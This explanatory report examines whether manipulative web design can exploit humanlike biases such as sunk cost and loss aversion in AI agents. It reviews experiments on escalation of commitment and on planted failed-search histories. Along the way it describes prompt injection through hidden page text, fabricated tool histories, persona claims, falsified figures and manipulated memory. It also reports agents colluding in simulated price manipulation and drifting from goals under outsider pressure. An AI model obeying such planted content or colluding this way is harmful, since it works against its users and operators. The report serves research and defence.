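# Whether Engagement-Maximizing Design Can Manipulate AI Agents Through Humanlike Cognitive Biases

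## What it would mean for an agent to be manipulated through a bias

Engagement-maximizing design is meant to keep users on a service or bring them back to it, whether or not this benefits them. For example, a video service may start the next episode a few seconds after the last one ends, so that the viewer has to act to stop watching. Many such techniques rely on known human cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound judgement, such as a reluctance to abandon something already paid for.

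Software now does some of the searching, browsing and buying that people used to do themselves. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) that works in a loop, choosing actions such as searches, clicks or tool calls and reading the results until it decides to stop. If language models have picked up human biases along with human language, a page that keeps people browsing might also keep an agent browsing, and someone could build pages for that purpose. The evidence is easy to misread because an agent can stay too long on a site, or buy the wrong thing, for reasons unrelated to bias.

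### How an agent works, and when it stops

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest direct flight from Vienna to Lisbon next Friday. The agent's operator, the person or company that sets it up and writes its standing instructions, may already have told it to compare at least three sellers. The model reads these instructions and the request, then writes an action, such as a search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model reads before writing its next action. In every round, the model can choose to stop and report an answer.

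Unless the operator has set a limit on steps or spending, the work ends only when the model decides to stop. A model with sound judgement would stop once the next step is likely to add less than it costs. Somebody pays for the computing in each round, and later rounds tend to cost more because the text grows.

The agent's decision to stop is therefore the obvious target for anyone who wants to prolong its work. A company that charges for each call to its search tool earns more when the agent keeps judging that one more search is worthwhile, and a competitor who wants to increase the operator's bill also benefits. Both can supply some of the text the agent uses to make that judgement. An adversary here is someone who controls content the agent reads, such as a web page or tool output, and wants the agent to act against its user's interest. The adversary normally has no access to the operator's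 instructions.

### Dark patterns and prompt injection

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they did not intend. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) traces the term to the designer Harry Brignull, who coined it in 2010 and now prefers "deceptive" to "dark". One of the paper's examples is a settings page on which a user must click 32 buttons to turn off all notifications. Another is an installation screen whose fine print adds a different company's software unless the user objects. A careless designer can also produce a confusing page, so the paper distinguishes dark patterns from bad design by intent, since the maker of a dark pattern wants the confusion and profits from it.

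Dark patterns and engagement-maximizing design overlap. The 32 buttons are examples of both, since they trick people into keeping the messages that draw them back to the app. Autoplay maximizes engagement but isn't a dark pattern, because it prolongs viewing without hiding anything. The extra software is a dark pattern that doesn't depend on engagement, since it only has to fool the user once.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which hardly affects people. In this attack, someone places instructions in content an agent reads so that it treats them as orders. A hotel's page might contain a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to book the most expensive room. The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the hotel's page as text, so it can mistake the hotel's instruction for one from the operator or user. The attack can work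 without any bias. Researchers have measured several human biases in language models, and others have shown that deceptive pages steer agents, but neither result establishes that the pages work through those biases.

### Sunk cost

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a course of action because of what has already been spent on it, even though that spending cannot be recovered. An unbiased decision-maker would consider only future costs and benefits.

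*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the classic study, in which a university theatre sold season tickets at $15, $13 or $8, with the price assigned to each buyer at random. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups, although everyone held the same tickets. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and their ticket use no longer differed significantly in the second half of the season.

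The same researchers found a much larger effect in a questionnaire. Students imagined running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar, just as a competitor brought out a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the last $1 million to finish it, compared with only 10 of 60 who would spend $1 million to build the plane when nothing had gone into it yet.

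In a series of investment decisions, the same tendency is called escalation of commitment, after work Barry Staw published in 1976. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes Staw's experiment, in which 240 students managed an imaginary company's money. Some gave $10 million to one of its two divisions, while others learned that a different financial officer had already done so. All then saw how the divisions had performed over five years and split another $20 million between them. Students gave the most to the previously funded division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. An unbiased chooser would judge the two divisions by their prospects and ignore who had made the first choice.

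Later replications have only partly supported Staw's findings. When Dhanda and colleagues ran the experiment with 400 people, those who had made the first choice gave it more money after bad results ($8.41 million on average) than those who had inherited it ($6.99 million). But both groups gave more after good results ($11.49 million and $9.02 million, respectively), the reverse of what Staw had found. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications named after Staw's paper, lists two earlier attempts, one with mixed results and one that failed. In the failed one, 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects. A language model that does not escalate in this experiment may therefore be behaving like many people.

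### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The coefficient λ (lambda) measures its strength. A decision-maker in effect multiplies losses by λ before comparing them with gains. When λ is 1, losses and equal gains count the same, and when λ is above 1, losses count for more.

Take a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10. On average it gains money:

0.5 × $15 − 0.5 × $10 = +$2.50

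Someone with λ = 2 feels the $10 loss as if it were $20:

0.5 × $15 − 0.5 × 2 × $10 = −$2.50

That person refuses the bet and would keep refusing until the prize reached $20. An unbiased chooser accepts it, at least when the stakes are too small for a loss to do serious harm.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered such bets to 25 graduate students. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an equal chance of winning $202. They also fitted a model to each student's choices, in which a gain of x dollars has the value x^α and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx^β. The median exponents were both 0.88, so each further dollar mattered slightly less than the one before, and the median λ was 2.25.

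Twenty-five students are a small basis for a general figure, but later research has come close to it. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955. Individuals vary a good deal around that average, however. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people in the US and found that about half would take gambles that lose money on average. Most earlier findings came from laboratory and student samples, so what counts as a "humanlike" λ depends on which people are measured.

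Designers can appeal to loss aversion without changing what anyone receives. A shop can offer a 10% discount to customers who order today, or credit the discount immediately and warn that it will disappear at midnight. The price is the same either way, but only the second wording presents not ordering as a loss.

### Variable reward

A variable reward arrives after an unpredictable number of actions. Slot machines pay out this way, and a social media feed with an occasional delightful post among many dull ones is similar.

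The classic experiments used animals. In his early work, B. F. Skinner gave a food pellet either for every press of a bar or for none. According to the foreword to Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015, first published in 1957), when he rewarded only the first press after each minute had passed, the number of presses went up, to his amazement. Ferster and Skinner later compared many such rules in pigeons. Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, a textbook figure that draws on Skinner's data, reports that rewards tied to the number of responses produce faster responding than rewards tied to elapsed time, and that unpredictable rewards produce steadier responding than predictable ones. It extends this pattern to people. Behaviour rewarded only some of the time also lasts longer once the rewards end than behaviour rewarded every time. This is called the *partial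 reinforcement extinction effect*. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* connects it with gamblers who keep playing through long runs of losses, but cites earlier work that calls the evidence on gambling sparse.

An unbiased chooser would continue as long as it expected to gain more than it lost from the next action, and would use the pattern of past rewards only to predict future ones. Persistence alone is therefore not a sign of bias. In *Brain Cells in the Avian ‘Prefrontal Cortex’ Code for Features*, pigeons played a kind of slot machine that rewarded them on 45.5% of trials. Unlike casino players, most of whom end up poorer, the pigeons risked nothing, so it always made sense for them to play.

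Even continuing after the rewards have stopped can be reasonable. Suppose a database has answered one query in ten, at random. Twenty queries in a row would then fail about 12% of the time by chance (0.9^20), so twenty failures are only weak evidence that the database has stopped answering. If it had answered every query until now, a single failure would be strong evidence. An agent that keeps trying for longer in the first case may just be drawing the right conclusion from the database's record.

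### Why a model without feelings might show these patterns

Explanations of the human biases often appeal to feelings. Arkes and Blumer trace the sunk cost effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. Laypeople seem to make a similar connection. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* found that participants expected the bias in beings they thought could see an action as wasteful and feel regret and frustration. They expected it in human adults, children and robots, but not in raccoons or babies.

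A language model could make the same choices for a different reason. It learns by predicting how human text continues, and that text includes many people who persist with something because of what they have already put into it. Given a record of heavy spending on a failing project, a model may continue it as a person would have, whether or not it feels anything. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter this way, and also through later training, in which people write instructions for the model and rate its answers. This account is plausible but has not been firmly demonstrated. The same text also includes economics textbooks that warn against sunk costs, and a model could just as well follow those. In people, at least, such knowledge did not help much, as Arkes and Blumer found the effect undiminished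 in students who had taken economics courses.

Experiments on agents measure choices, steps and money. A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 for a language model summarises which bets it took, but doesn't show whether it experiences anything when it loses.

### Three questions to put to every case

A researcher can test for a bias by presenting two versions of a situation that differ only in something that should not matter, then checking whether behaviour changes. Malberg and colleagues build their tests this way. In one, a marketing manager has to decide what share of a budget to allocate, and half the prompts first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The number carries no information, so answers that shift when it is included suggest a bias. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the comparison needs many runs.

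It takes some care to decide what should not matter to an agent. An agent that has read nine of ten documents has a good reason to read the tenth, because little work remains. Arkes and Blumer faced a related problem with their radar-proof plane. The money still to spend was $1 million in both versions, but one version ended with a $10 million plane and the other with a $1 million plane, which students might have expected to be shoddy. So they repeated the version without past spending at $10 million, and again 10 students said yes and 50 said no. This rules out the shoddy plane as the explanation, although starting now cost ten times as much as finishing. Both comparisons are needed because the first kept the remaining spending equal and the second kept the total cost of the plane equal.

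Does a control rule out simpler explanations? Imagine that an agent is searching a site for a document, and a banner appears: "Your search is 80% complete. Leave now and you will lose your results. Continue to page 9." The agent continues. It may have done so because of the sunk cost or the threatened loss. But it may also have

- obeyed an instruction, since the banner contains one (and an operator who wrote "always finish what you start" would have given it another);
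- believed false information, if the site in fact saves all results, in which case an unbiased chooser who believed the banner might have gone on too;
- not noticed something, such as a small link that ends the search and downloads what it has found.

Each possibility needs its own control. The researcher can delete the order and keep the progress figure, tell the agent truthfully that its results are safe, or make the exit plain and check that the agent can find it. If the agent still continues longer with the progress figure than without it, and the figure has no bearing on what page 9 is likely to contain, a bias becomes the better explanation. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that removes hidden orders will not stop a true statement from triggering a bias.

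To manipulate an agent through a bias, an adversary must be able to trigger the change in behavior through content it controls, and it must gain from that change. An experimenter can write a past investment into the agent's instructions, but a website owner normally cannot. The owner would have to get the agent to make the investment, for example by spreading an answer over twelve pages or by charging a small deposit early on. The agent's extra work must also benefit the adversary. More page views may pay a site that sells advertising by the view, but a site without such income only bears the cost of serving them. Some biases would work against a seller. For example, an agent that weighs losses heavily might refuse a risky purchase that an unbiased one would make.

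## An investment decision after a first investment has failed

Staw's experiment on escalation of commitment is easy to turn into a test for language models because the whole task is text: a company's accounts, a decision, the results and a second decision. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran it and three variations on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers. Over 6,500 trials, the model cut funding to failing divisions when it decided alone, but apparently backed them heavily in two of the variations. Barkett and colleagues call their work the first investigation of this bias in language models, although Malberg and colleagues had already built a test in which a model is asked whether it would change a past decision made by itself or by someone else.

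### The model on its own

In the first study, o4-mini played a financial executive at a company with two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products. As in Staw's original, the model either used ten years of financial data to choose which division received the first $10 million, or played a new hire who inherited a predecessor's choice. It was then told how the next five years had gone and divided another $20 million between the divisions. For each role, the funded division did well in half the trials and badly in the rest, making four groups of 500 trials.

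The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that o4-mini gave the originally funded division from the second budget.

| | Chose the division itself | Inherited the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results | 4.65 | 5.18 |
| Good results | 14.41 | 14.19 |

The students in Staw's experiment gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Dhanda and colleagues found only partial support for this result. o4-mini instead gave such a division the least. In the 500 trials where the model had made the failed choice, it never gave that division more than $8 million, which was less than half of the money. After good results, the amount did not differ significantly by who had made the first choice.

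The reversal amounts to $0.53 million, less than 3% of the budget, and other features of the prompts could explain it. Staw had his students write their names on every page to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, which is a reason to cut a failing division no matter who chose it. The model also picked the division in one role, while in the other it was picked at random, so if o4-mini usually favoured the same division, the two groups of trials involved different accounts.

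The division's results mattered far more, moving the average by $9 million to $10 million. Five bad years can help predict the next five, so this isn't evidence of bias. The company had already spent $10 million in every trial, so the study can show whether making the choice matters, but not whether the earlier spending does.

### Advising someone else

In the second study, the company's financial vice-president had made the first investment and now asked the model, as an outside consultant, about the next $20 million. The vice-president proposed either to reinvest in the same division, which Barkett and colleagues call the escalation plan, or to move the money to the other one, which they call the rational plan. They report these rates of "support":

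| | Plan to reinvest | Plan to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad results | 0% | 12.6% |

If support means agreeing with the vice-president, the figures contradict the first study. The model would then have approved leaving a successful division 85.8% of the time, but a failing one only 12.6% of the time. When it decided alone, it gave about $14 million to successful divisions and about $5 million to failing ones.

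The figures make sense if they count how often the model recommended more money for the original division than the vice-president had proposed. A plan to reinvest left little room for a higher recommendation, which would explain the 5.6% and 0%. On this reading, the model usually objected to the vice-president's plan to leave a successful division but seldom to a plan to leave a failing one. Barkett and colleagues do not define the figures this way, and they sometimes describe them as agreement with the plan. But their statistical analysis treats the figures as support for escalation, as this reading requires.

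On that reading, the advisor behaved much like the lone investor. The overall 26% support for escalation would then be misleading, because most of that support comes from cases in which the original division was doing well and it made sense to keep funding it. The label "rational plan" is accurate only for the trials with bad results.

### Two agents deciding together

In the third study by Barkett and colleagues, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the second investment. In all 500 trials, the agents were responsible for the first investment, which had failed. In 251 trials the agents were peers who decided jointly, and in the other 249 one was a vice-president with the final say and the other was an assistant who could only advise. The peers escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% for the pairs with a hierarchy.

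Both rates look very high beside the first study, in which the lone model never gave the failing division half the money. But Barkett and colleagues do not define what counted as escalation here, and their figures contain an error. They list the average share that went to Consumer Products as 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, which are the same numbers as the escalation rates. They also give the average over all trials as 0.487, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have a combined average of about 0.73. The gap between the two divisions averaged $12.7 million, equivalent to a split of roughly $16.4 million and $3.6 million. The agents therefore tended to concentrate the money, but we can't tell from this how often the failing division got the larger part. Barkett and colleagues even list this study among those in which the model behaved rationally.

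If the rates are right, conformity is one possible explanation. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares group discussions among people with those among language models, and finds that the models' answers followed their peers' answers more closely. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs making risky decisions and found that agents moved towards their partners about as much as people did, but with little of the mutual adjustment seen between people. Conformity would explain why two agents agree, but not why they agree on the failing division when the same model working alone prefers the other one.

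Two other papers make the result more puzzling. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that the majority view after agents discuss a question usually matches the answer the underlying model gives when asked directly, so two copies of o4-mini should have cut the failing division. The greater influence of peers is also unusual. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), either a colleague of equal rank or a partner in the firm challenged the estimates of agents doing audit work. The two challenges had indistinguishable effects in four of five GPT-6 configurations and in Opus, but the partner's challenge had more effect in several other models, including Sonnet and Haiku.

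These findings concern audit estimates, not investments, so they don't refute the 99.2%. Still, the experiment behind that figure needs to be repeated, with a report of how much money the failing division received and a test of a lone agent given three rounds to reconsider. Without the lone-agent test, we can't separate the effect of a partner from the effect of a longer exchange.

### A character with a stake in the failing division

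The fourth study produced the most quoted result. The model received a system message, the standing instructions that an operator writes, giving it the role of a vice-president of finance who had championed one research division for over twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one gained momentum. The vice-president held stock options that depended on the declining division, feared for their job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model had to divide $50 million between the two divisions.

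On average, the failing division received 68.95% of the money, about $34.5 million, and it received at least 60% in 97.45% of the 2,000 trials. The results varied little. The median and the lower quartile were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least half the trials returned one of those two numbers. The average and the number of trials in each range suggest that nearly all of them did. The reported significance test treats the trials as 2,000 separate judgements, but near-copies of two answers are weaker evidence than that.

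The larger problem is that the stock options gave the character a reason to fund the division that had nothing to do with the earlier investment. Suppose the options will pay $500,000 if the division recovers, and extra funding raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. The funding is then worth 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000 to the executive. It would be worth the same to a new executive with the same options who had never supported the division. Funding the division for this reason may be bad for the company, but a conflict of interest can explain that choice without a sunk cost effect.

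Every version of the prompt included the past commitment. Barkett and colleagues compared the average allocation with an even split, which shows that the prompt as a whole led the model to favour the failing division, but not which part of the prompt did so. They also asked the model to decide as a leader facing sunk costs, concerns about reputation and a long-standing professional identity, so the model may have been playing that role. A better experiment would include or omit the twenty years of support and the options independently, giving four versions of the prompt. If the twenty years of support led the model to give the division more even when it held no options, the incentive could not be the reason.

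Later experiments show that a role or an incentive can easily change a recommendation when nobody has sunk any money. In one example from *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), a model given the same extracts from a company's filing recommended buying in the role of an investor who only buys shares, and selling in the role of a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines advice on research spending when the chief executive's bonus depends on operating income. It reports that models can present helping the executive earn the bonus as a business reason for their recommendation. The study varies who benefits from the decision in order to distinguish a response to the incentive from general caution about investing. The stock options in Barkett and colleagues' prompt needed the same kind of check.

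A persona can also hide the effect an experimenter wants to measure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether a model would be more likely to grant a costly request after receiving a favour. The model agreed every time when one sentence described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never when one described it as skeptical and independent. The favour made no difference in either case. The career, divorce and tuition bills in the investment prompt may similarly have influenced the decision so strongly that the past commitment had little effect.

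### Experiments that remove the earlier investment

Bose also ran the comparison missing from Barkett and colleagues' work, giving a model business cases with and without a sentence about money already spent. The model was gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download from OpenAI. Bose varied whether the prompt named the bias, whether the case came from a textbook or was invented, and whether the model had a persona. Across the twelve combinations, the sentence changed how often the model chose to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points, and in nine of them it made no difference. The effect in humans is about 35 points. Bose also cites a separate study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk cost effects in eight models.

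*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found a trace of the bias in Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. Jev was given an investment question from Arkes and Blumer and an adapted version, each with and without the earlier spending. In all 2,000 responses, it chose not to invest. But mentioning the earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original question, and from 0% to about 9% in the adapted one.

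In both experiments, the questions strongly favored one option. Bose's cases stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, and Jev gave investing almost no chance to begin with. A shift of 5 to 9 points changes a decision only when the options are nearly tied, and neither experiment included such a case, so the sunk cost effect could be present in these models and still go unnoticed.

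*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tested whether a model's record of past actions changes its later choices. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, played a silver trader whom another bank asks to help manipulate the price. In one experiment, the model saw a real trader's messages from a court case, presented as its own. A longer record of collusion did not make it significantly more likely to continue colluding, but with ten simulations per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

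Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the two-stage investment task on a 2026 model, so the o4-mini result describes only one small model from early 2025. Running thousands of trials on a single model makes its average more precise but doesn't show how another model would behave, and models differ in how readily they give up. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a fishing game designed to measure whether people stick with goals they should abandon. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, instead switched goals more often than the game required, perhaps partly because it often failed to name an available option.

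### What an adversary could use

The strongest effect came from a persona in the system message, which a website's owner normally cannot edit. The owner could write on a page that the agent has championed a certain supplier for twenty years, but this would work only if the agent accepted a claim about its own identity from an outside source. Barkett and colleagues did not test this, and an agent that accepted such a claim would also be vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection.

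An operator might create this vulnerability by accident. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a realistic character by describing it as the manager who brought in a supplier and has always defended that supplier. The supplier could then benefit at every renewal without doing anything. The operator can avoid this by leaving out the history, or check for the effect by testing the agent with and without it.

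Outsiders can more easily supply the facts the agent relies on. In the first study, changing a division's results from bad to good raised its funding by more than $9 million, while responsibility for a failed choice lowered it by about $500,000. A supplier that wanted an agent to keep paying would do better to falsify its performance figures than to remind the agent of its past commitment. That would be deception, and the defence is to check the figures against another source.

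Other parties can also influence the agent through messages. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, a reviewer from outside the firm never moved the agent's estimate significantly less than a colleague of the same rank did, so outsiders may not need to pose as insiders. In Margolin's simulation, the other bank controlled only its own chat messages. When that bank asked neutrally for help, the agent traded in the requested direction 5% of the time. This rose to 25% when the bank warned that both banks would lose money, and to 33% when it added that the agent was the one who had to prevent the losses, though the difference between 25% and 33% was not statistically clear. Every version contained a request, and the warning added a claim about what would happen, so the agent may have been complying with the request or believing the warning.

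Some agents also keep a record of earlier work between sessions, and an outsider who can alter that record may not need a persona. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) notes that manipulated work histories could steer search agents towards incorrect answers.

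## Search agents that inherit a record of failed work

The investment tasks gave earlier spending as a figure in a prompt, but a search agent has a more concrete past in its earlier queries and their results. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of failed searches and measured whether they then tried a different line of search. Most agents switched slightly less often than they did without the record, and one switched far less often. Telling the agents that someone else had done the failed searches made no detectable difference, which is hard to reconcile with a common explanation of the bias in people.

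### A dead end among invented documents

Xiao and Yu wrote a program that generated 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and organizations, so that no model could answer from memory. Each collection held between 19 and 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long, and came with a question that took four of the documents to answer. The agent could use one tool to search by keyword, which returned the titles and snippets of up to three documents, and another to open one document in full. It had to answer after 12 calls to these tools.

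One question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. According to the event's entry, the curator belonged to the delegation from Halcyon Observatory. The delegation's entry identifies the curator as its leader, Dagny Hollman. According to her biography, she left in 1951 to start an organization in Harrowgate, which a founding record identifies as Cobalt Laboratories. Another path leads from the event's organizing committee through a woman called Ilsa Kalvane to a company called Meridian Analytics, but it is a dead end because nothing on it connects to the curator.

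Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten steps along the dead end into the agent's context, formatted as its own tool calls. The agent had not made these calls, but the results were what the search tool returns for those queries. They ended with a message telling the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off and then answer. The agent could still make all 12 of its own calls.

An agent counted as switching if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route. This criterion is lenient, and it does not measure how long the agent took to switch or whether it answered correctly.

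### Separating the failed work from the length of the text

Ten extra steps make the text longer, and a model may search less well after any long text, regardless of its content. Xiao and Yu therefore wrote a neutral record with the same number of steps and results per search, and nearly the same length (within 5%). Its searches concerned unrelated people and organizations in the same collection, and its results included no document from either route.

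This control splits the total drop in switching into two parts. If p₀ is the switching rate with no record, p_N the rate after the neutral record and p_D the rate after the dead end, then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the effect of having a long record at all, and the second is the additional effect of the dead end. For Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, switching fell from 100% with no record to 87% after the neutral one and 23.5% after the dead end:

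76.5 = 13 + 63.5 percentage points

With no record, all nine models in this comparison switched every time. The table shows what happened after each ten-step record.

| Model | Switched after neutral record | Switched after dead end | Drop due to dead end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
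| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

Every drop except MiniMax's was statistically significant, but most were small. GPT-5.6 Luna's drop was seven collections out of 197. A tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, is missing because its safety layer filters out fabricated tool histories.

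The neutral record also contains ten searches that found nothing useful, so the agent inherits about as much wasted work in both cases. But the searches in the dead-end record all follow one lead that the agent can pursue further, which introduces differences besides past investment. The instruction to continue "from where you left off" points to a definite next step only after the dead end. The dead-end record also contains something that looks like an answer, since the question asks for an organization and Meridian Analytics is one. An agent that gave this answer immediately would count as failing to switch, even though it had not persisted with anything.

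Qwen3-Next's switching had already fallen sharply after two dead-end steps, a very small investment. An effect of past effort should grow with the amount of effort, whereas a misleading lead or an instruction to continue could have most of its effect immediately.

### Whether it matters whose work failed

Self-justification is a common explanation of escalation in people. Someone who chose a failing project keeps funding it because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Staw therefore varied who had made the first investment. If agents persist in order to justify themselves, they should give up a dead end more readily when someone else followed it.

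Xiao and Yu tested this by summarizing identical steps either as the work the agent had done so far or as notes left by a previous assistant. None of the ten models, now including Fable 5, showed a detectable difference in switching. For eight, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was attributed to another assistant, the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result agrees with the investment task of Barkett and colleagues, where o4-mini gave a failing division slightly less money if it had chosen that division itself.

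However, the ten null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The summaries were short lines of text in the user's message, while the main experiment used what looked like the agent's own tool calls. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported difference is exactly zero, with the margin of error that arises when both rates are 100%, so these models probably switched in every trial under both descriptions. If so, the summary didn't stop them from switching, and there was no effect for ownership to change. Qwen3-Next is a more useful test because at least one of its rates was well below 100%.

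Other experiments suggest that a model can be less likely to change an answer when that answer is presented as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. This difference disappeared when the researchers presented the visible answer as another model's. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, showed humanlike consistency that depended on free choice.

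*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) offers mixed evidence on this point. It planted wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the mistakes appeared as the model's own earlier replies and 39% when the user suggested them. But on controversial claims, the models reversed their position to match a planted reply of their own in 28% of responses, and to match the user in 18%.

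So some models may favour an answer because they produced it. Xiao and Yu found that describing failed searches as the agent's own doesn't create the same attachment, at least when the agent has no evidence beyond the user's statement.

### Continuing a pattern in the text

The search agents may simply be continuing a pattern in the text. After ten searches along one line, an eleventh is a likely continuation, regardless of who made the first ten or what resources they used. This would also explain why Bose found almost no effect from a sentence about money already spent, since a single sentence contains no series of actions to continue. But the difference could also arise because the search agents, unlike Bose's model, had to work out for themselves that continuing was pointless.

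Self-justification and pattern continuation make different predictions when an agent's earlier actions are meaningless. A model has nothing to justify in a string of random characters, but it could still copy it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested something close to this with agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. In the original version, the agents pursued a temporary goal before having to return to their main one, and most drifted from the main goal. The researchers then replaced the agents' earlier actions with nonsense sentences. The more of these an agent had in its context, the worse it did at returning to useful work. One long message of a single repeated token, matched to the original in length, had much less effect. The paper calls the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between the nonsense results and the original drift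 were not statistically significant, and the models date from 2024.

Newer models can also continue another model's drift from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize a fund's profits while messages from outsiders urged them to care about emissions. Starting from scratch, all the newer models kept to profit for 30 steps. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had given in to the messages, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to maximizing profit. In a similar simulation of an emergency room, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model. The experiment does not rule out self-justification, since the new model may have treated the inherited record as its own.

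Repetition strengthens the tendency. Nam and colleagues planted randomly chosen wrong options in multiple-choice science questions. After two repetitions, 70% of Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers matched the planted one, and after ten, 99% did. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones than a long context alone would cause, and that this affects larger models too.

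However, simple copying can't explain all of Xiao and Yu's results. The neutral record also sets a pattern, with ten searches for people unrelated to the question, but eight of the nine models abandoned that pattern every time. They were more likely to continue a line of searching that appeared relevant. In most models, then, the dead end may work chiefly as a misleading lead that the agent follows for somewhat too long. An agent could do this without giving any weight to past effort, and a person taking over a colleague's notes could make the same mistake.

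A better test would give two agents the same findings about Ilsa Kalvane but tell one that the findings took two searches and the other that they took forty. If the higher number alone made an agent less likely to switch to another lead, and neither record made the Kalvane lead look more promising than the other did, that would be evidence of a sunk cost effect.

### Agents that do the failed work themselves

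Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version without a planted record. They rigged the results of the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end, then let the search tool work normally. An agent counted as switching only if it made a productive search after the fifth.

In the trials that got that far, nine of the ten models changed course between 78% and 99% of the time, while Haiku 4.5 did so 49% of the time.

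Many trials ended before a sixth search, either because the agent answered or because it ran out of calls (opening a document also counted as a call). Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's trials (12.5%) reached a sixth search. It switched in 96% of them, but these may be the trials in which it was already less confident in its lead. The trials that ended early are another reason to suspect that the 63.5-point drop partly reflects Qwen3-Next answering too soon. There was also no comparison group with neutral results, so we can't tell how much the failed work itself hindered the agents.

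The selection problem mostly doesn't apply to Opus 5, which reached a normal search in 99.5% of its trials. It switched in 85% of all trials, the same rate as after the planted dead end. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the number of failed steps and the calls remaining, but the results show no sign that Opus 5 sticks more to work it has actually done than to planted work.

### Giving up a goal as late as people do

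These experiments have no human participants, so they cannot show whether agents persist more or less than people would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, by Molinaro, August and colleagues, compares five models with existing data from people in a fishing game. The player earns a point for each net filled with one kind of animal. Each round offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish. The player adds one of these to the net, but switching to a different animal empties it first. The offers sometimes change suddenly, making it better to abandon a partly filled net.

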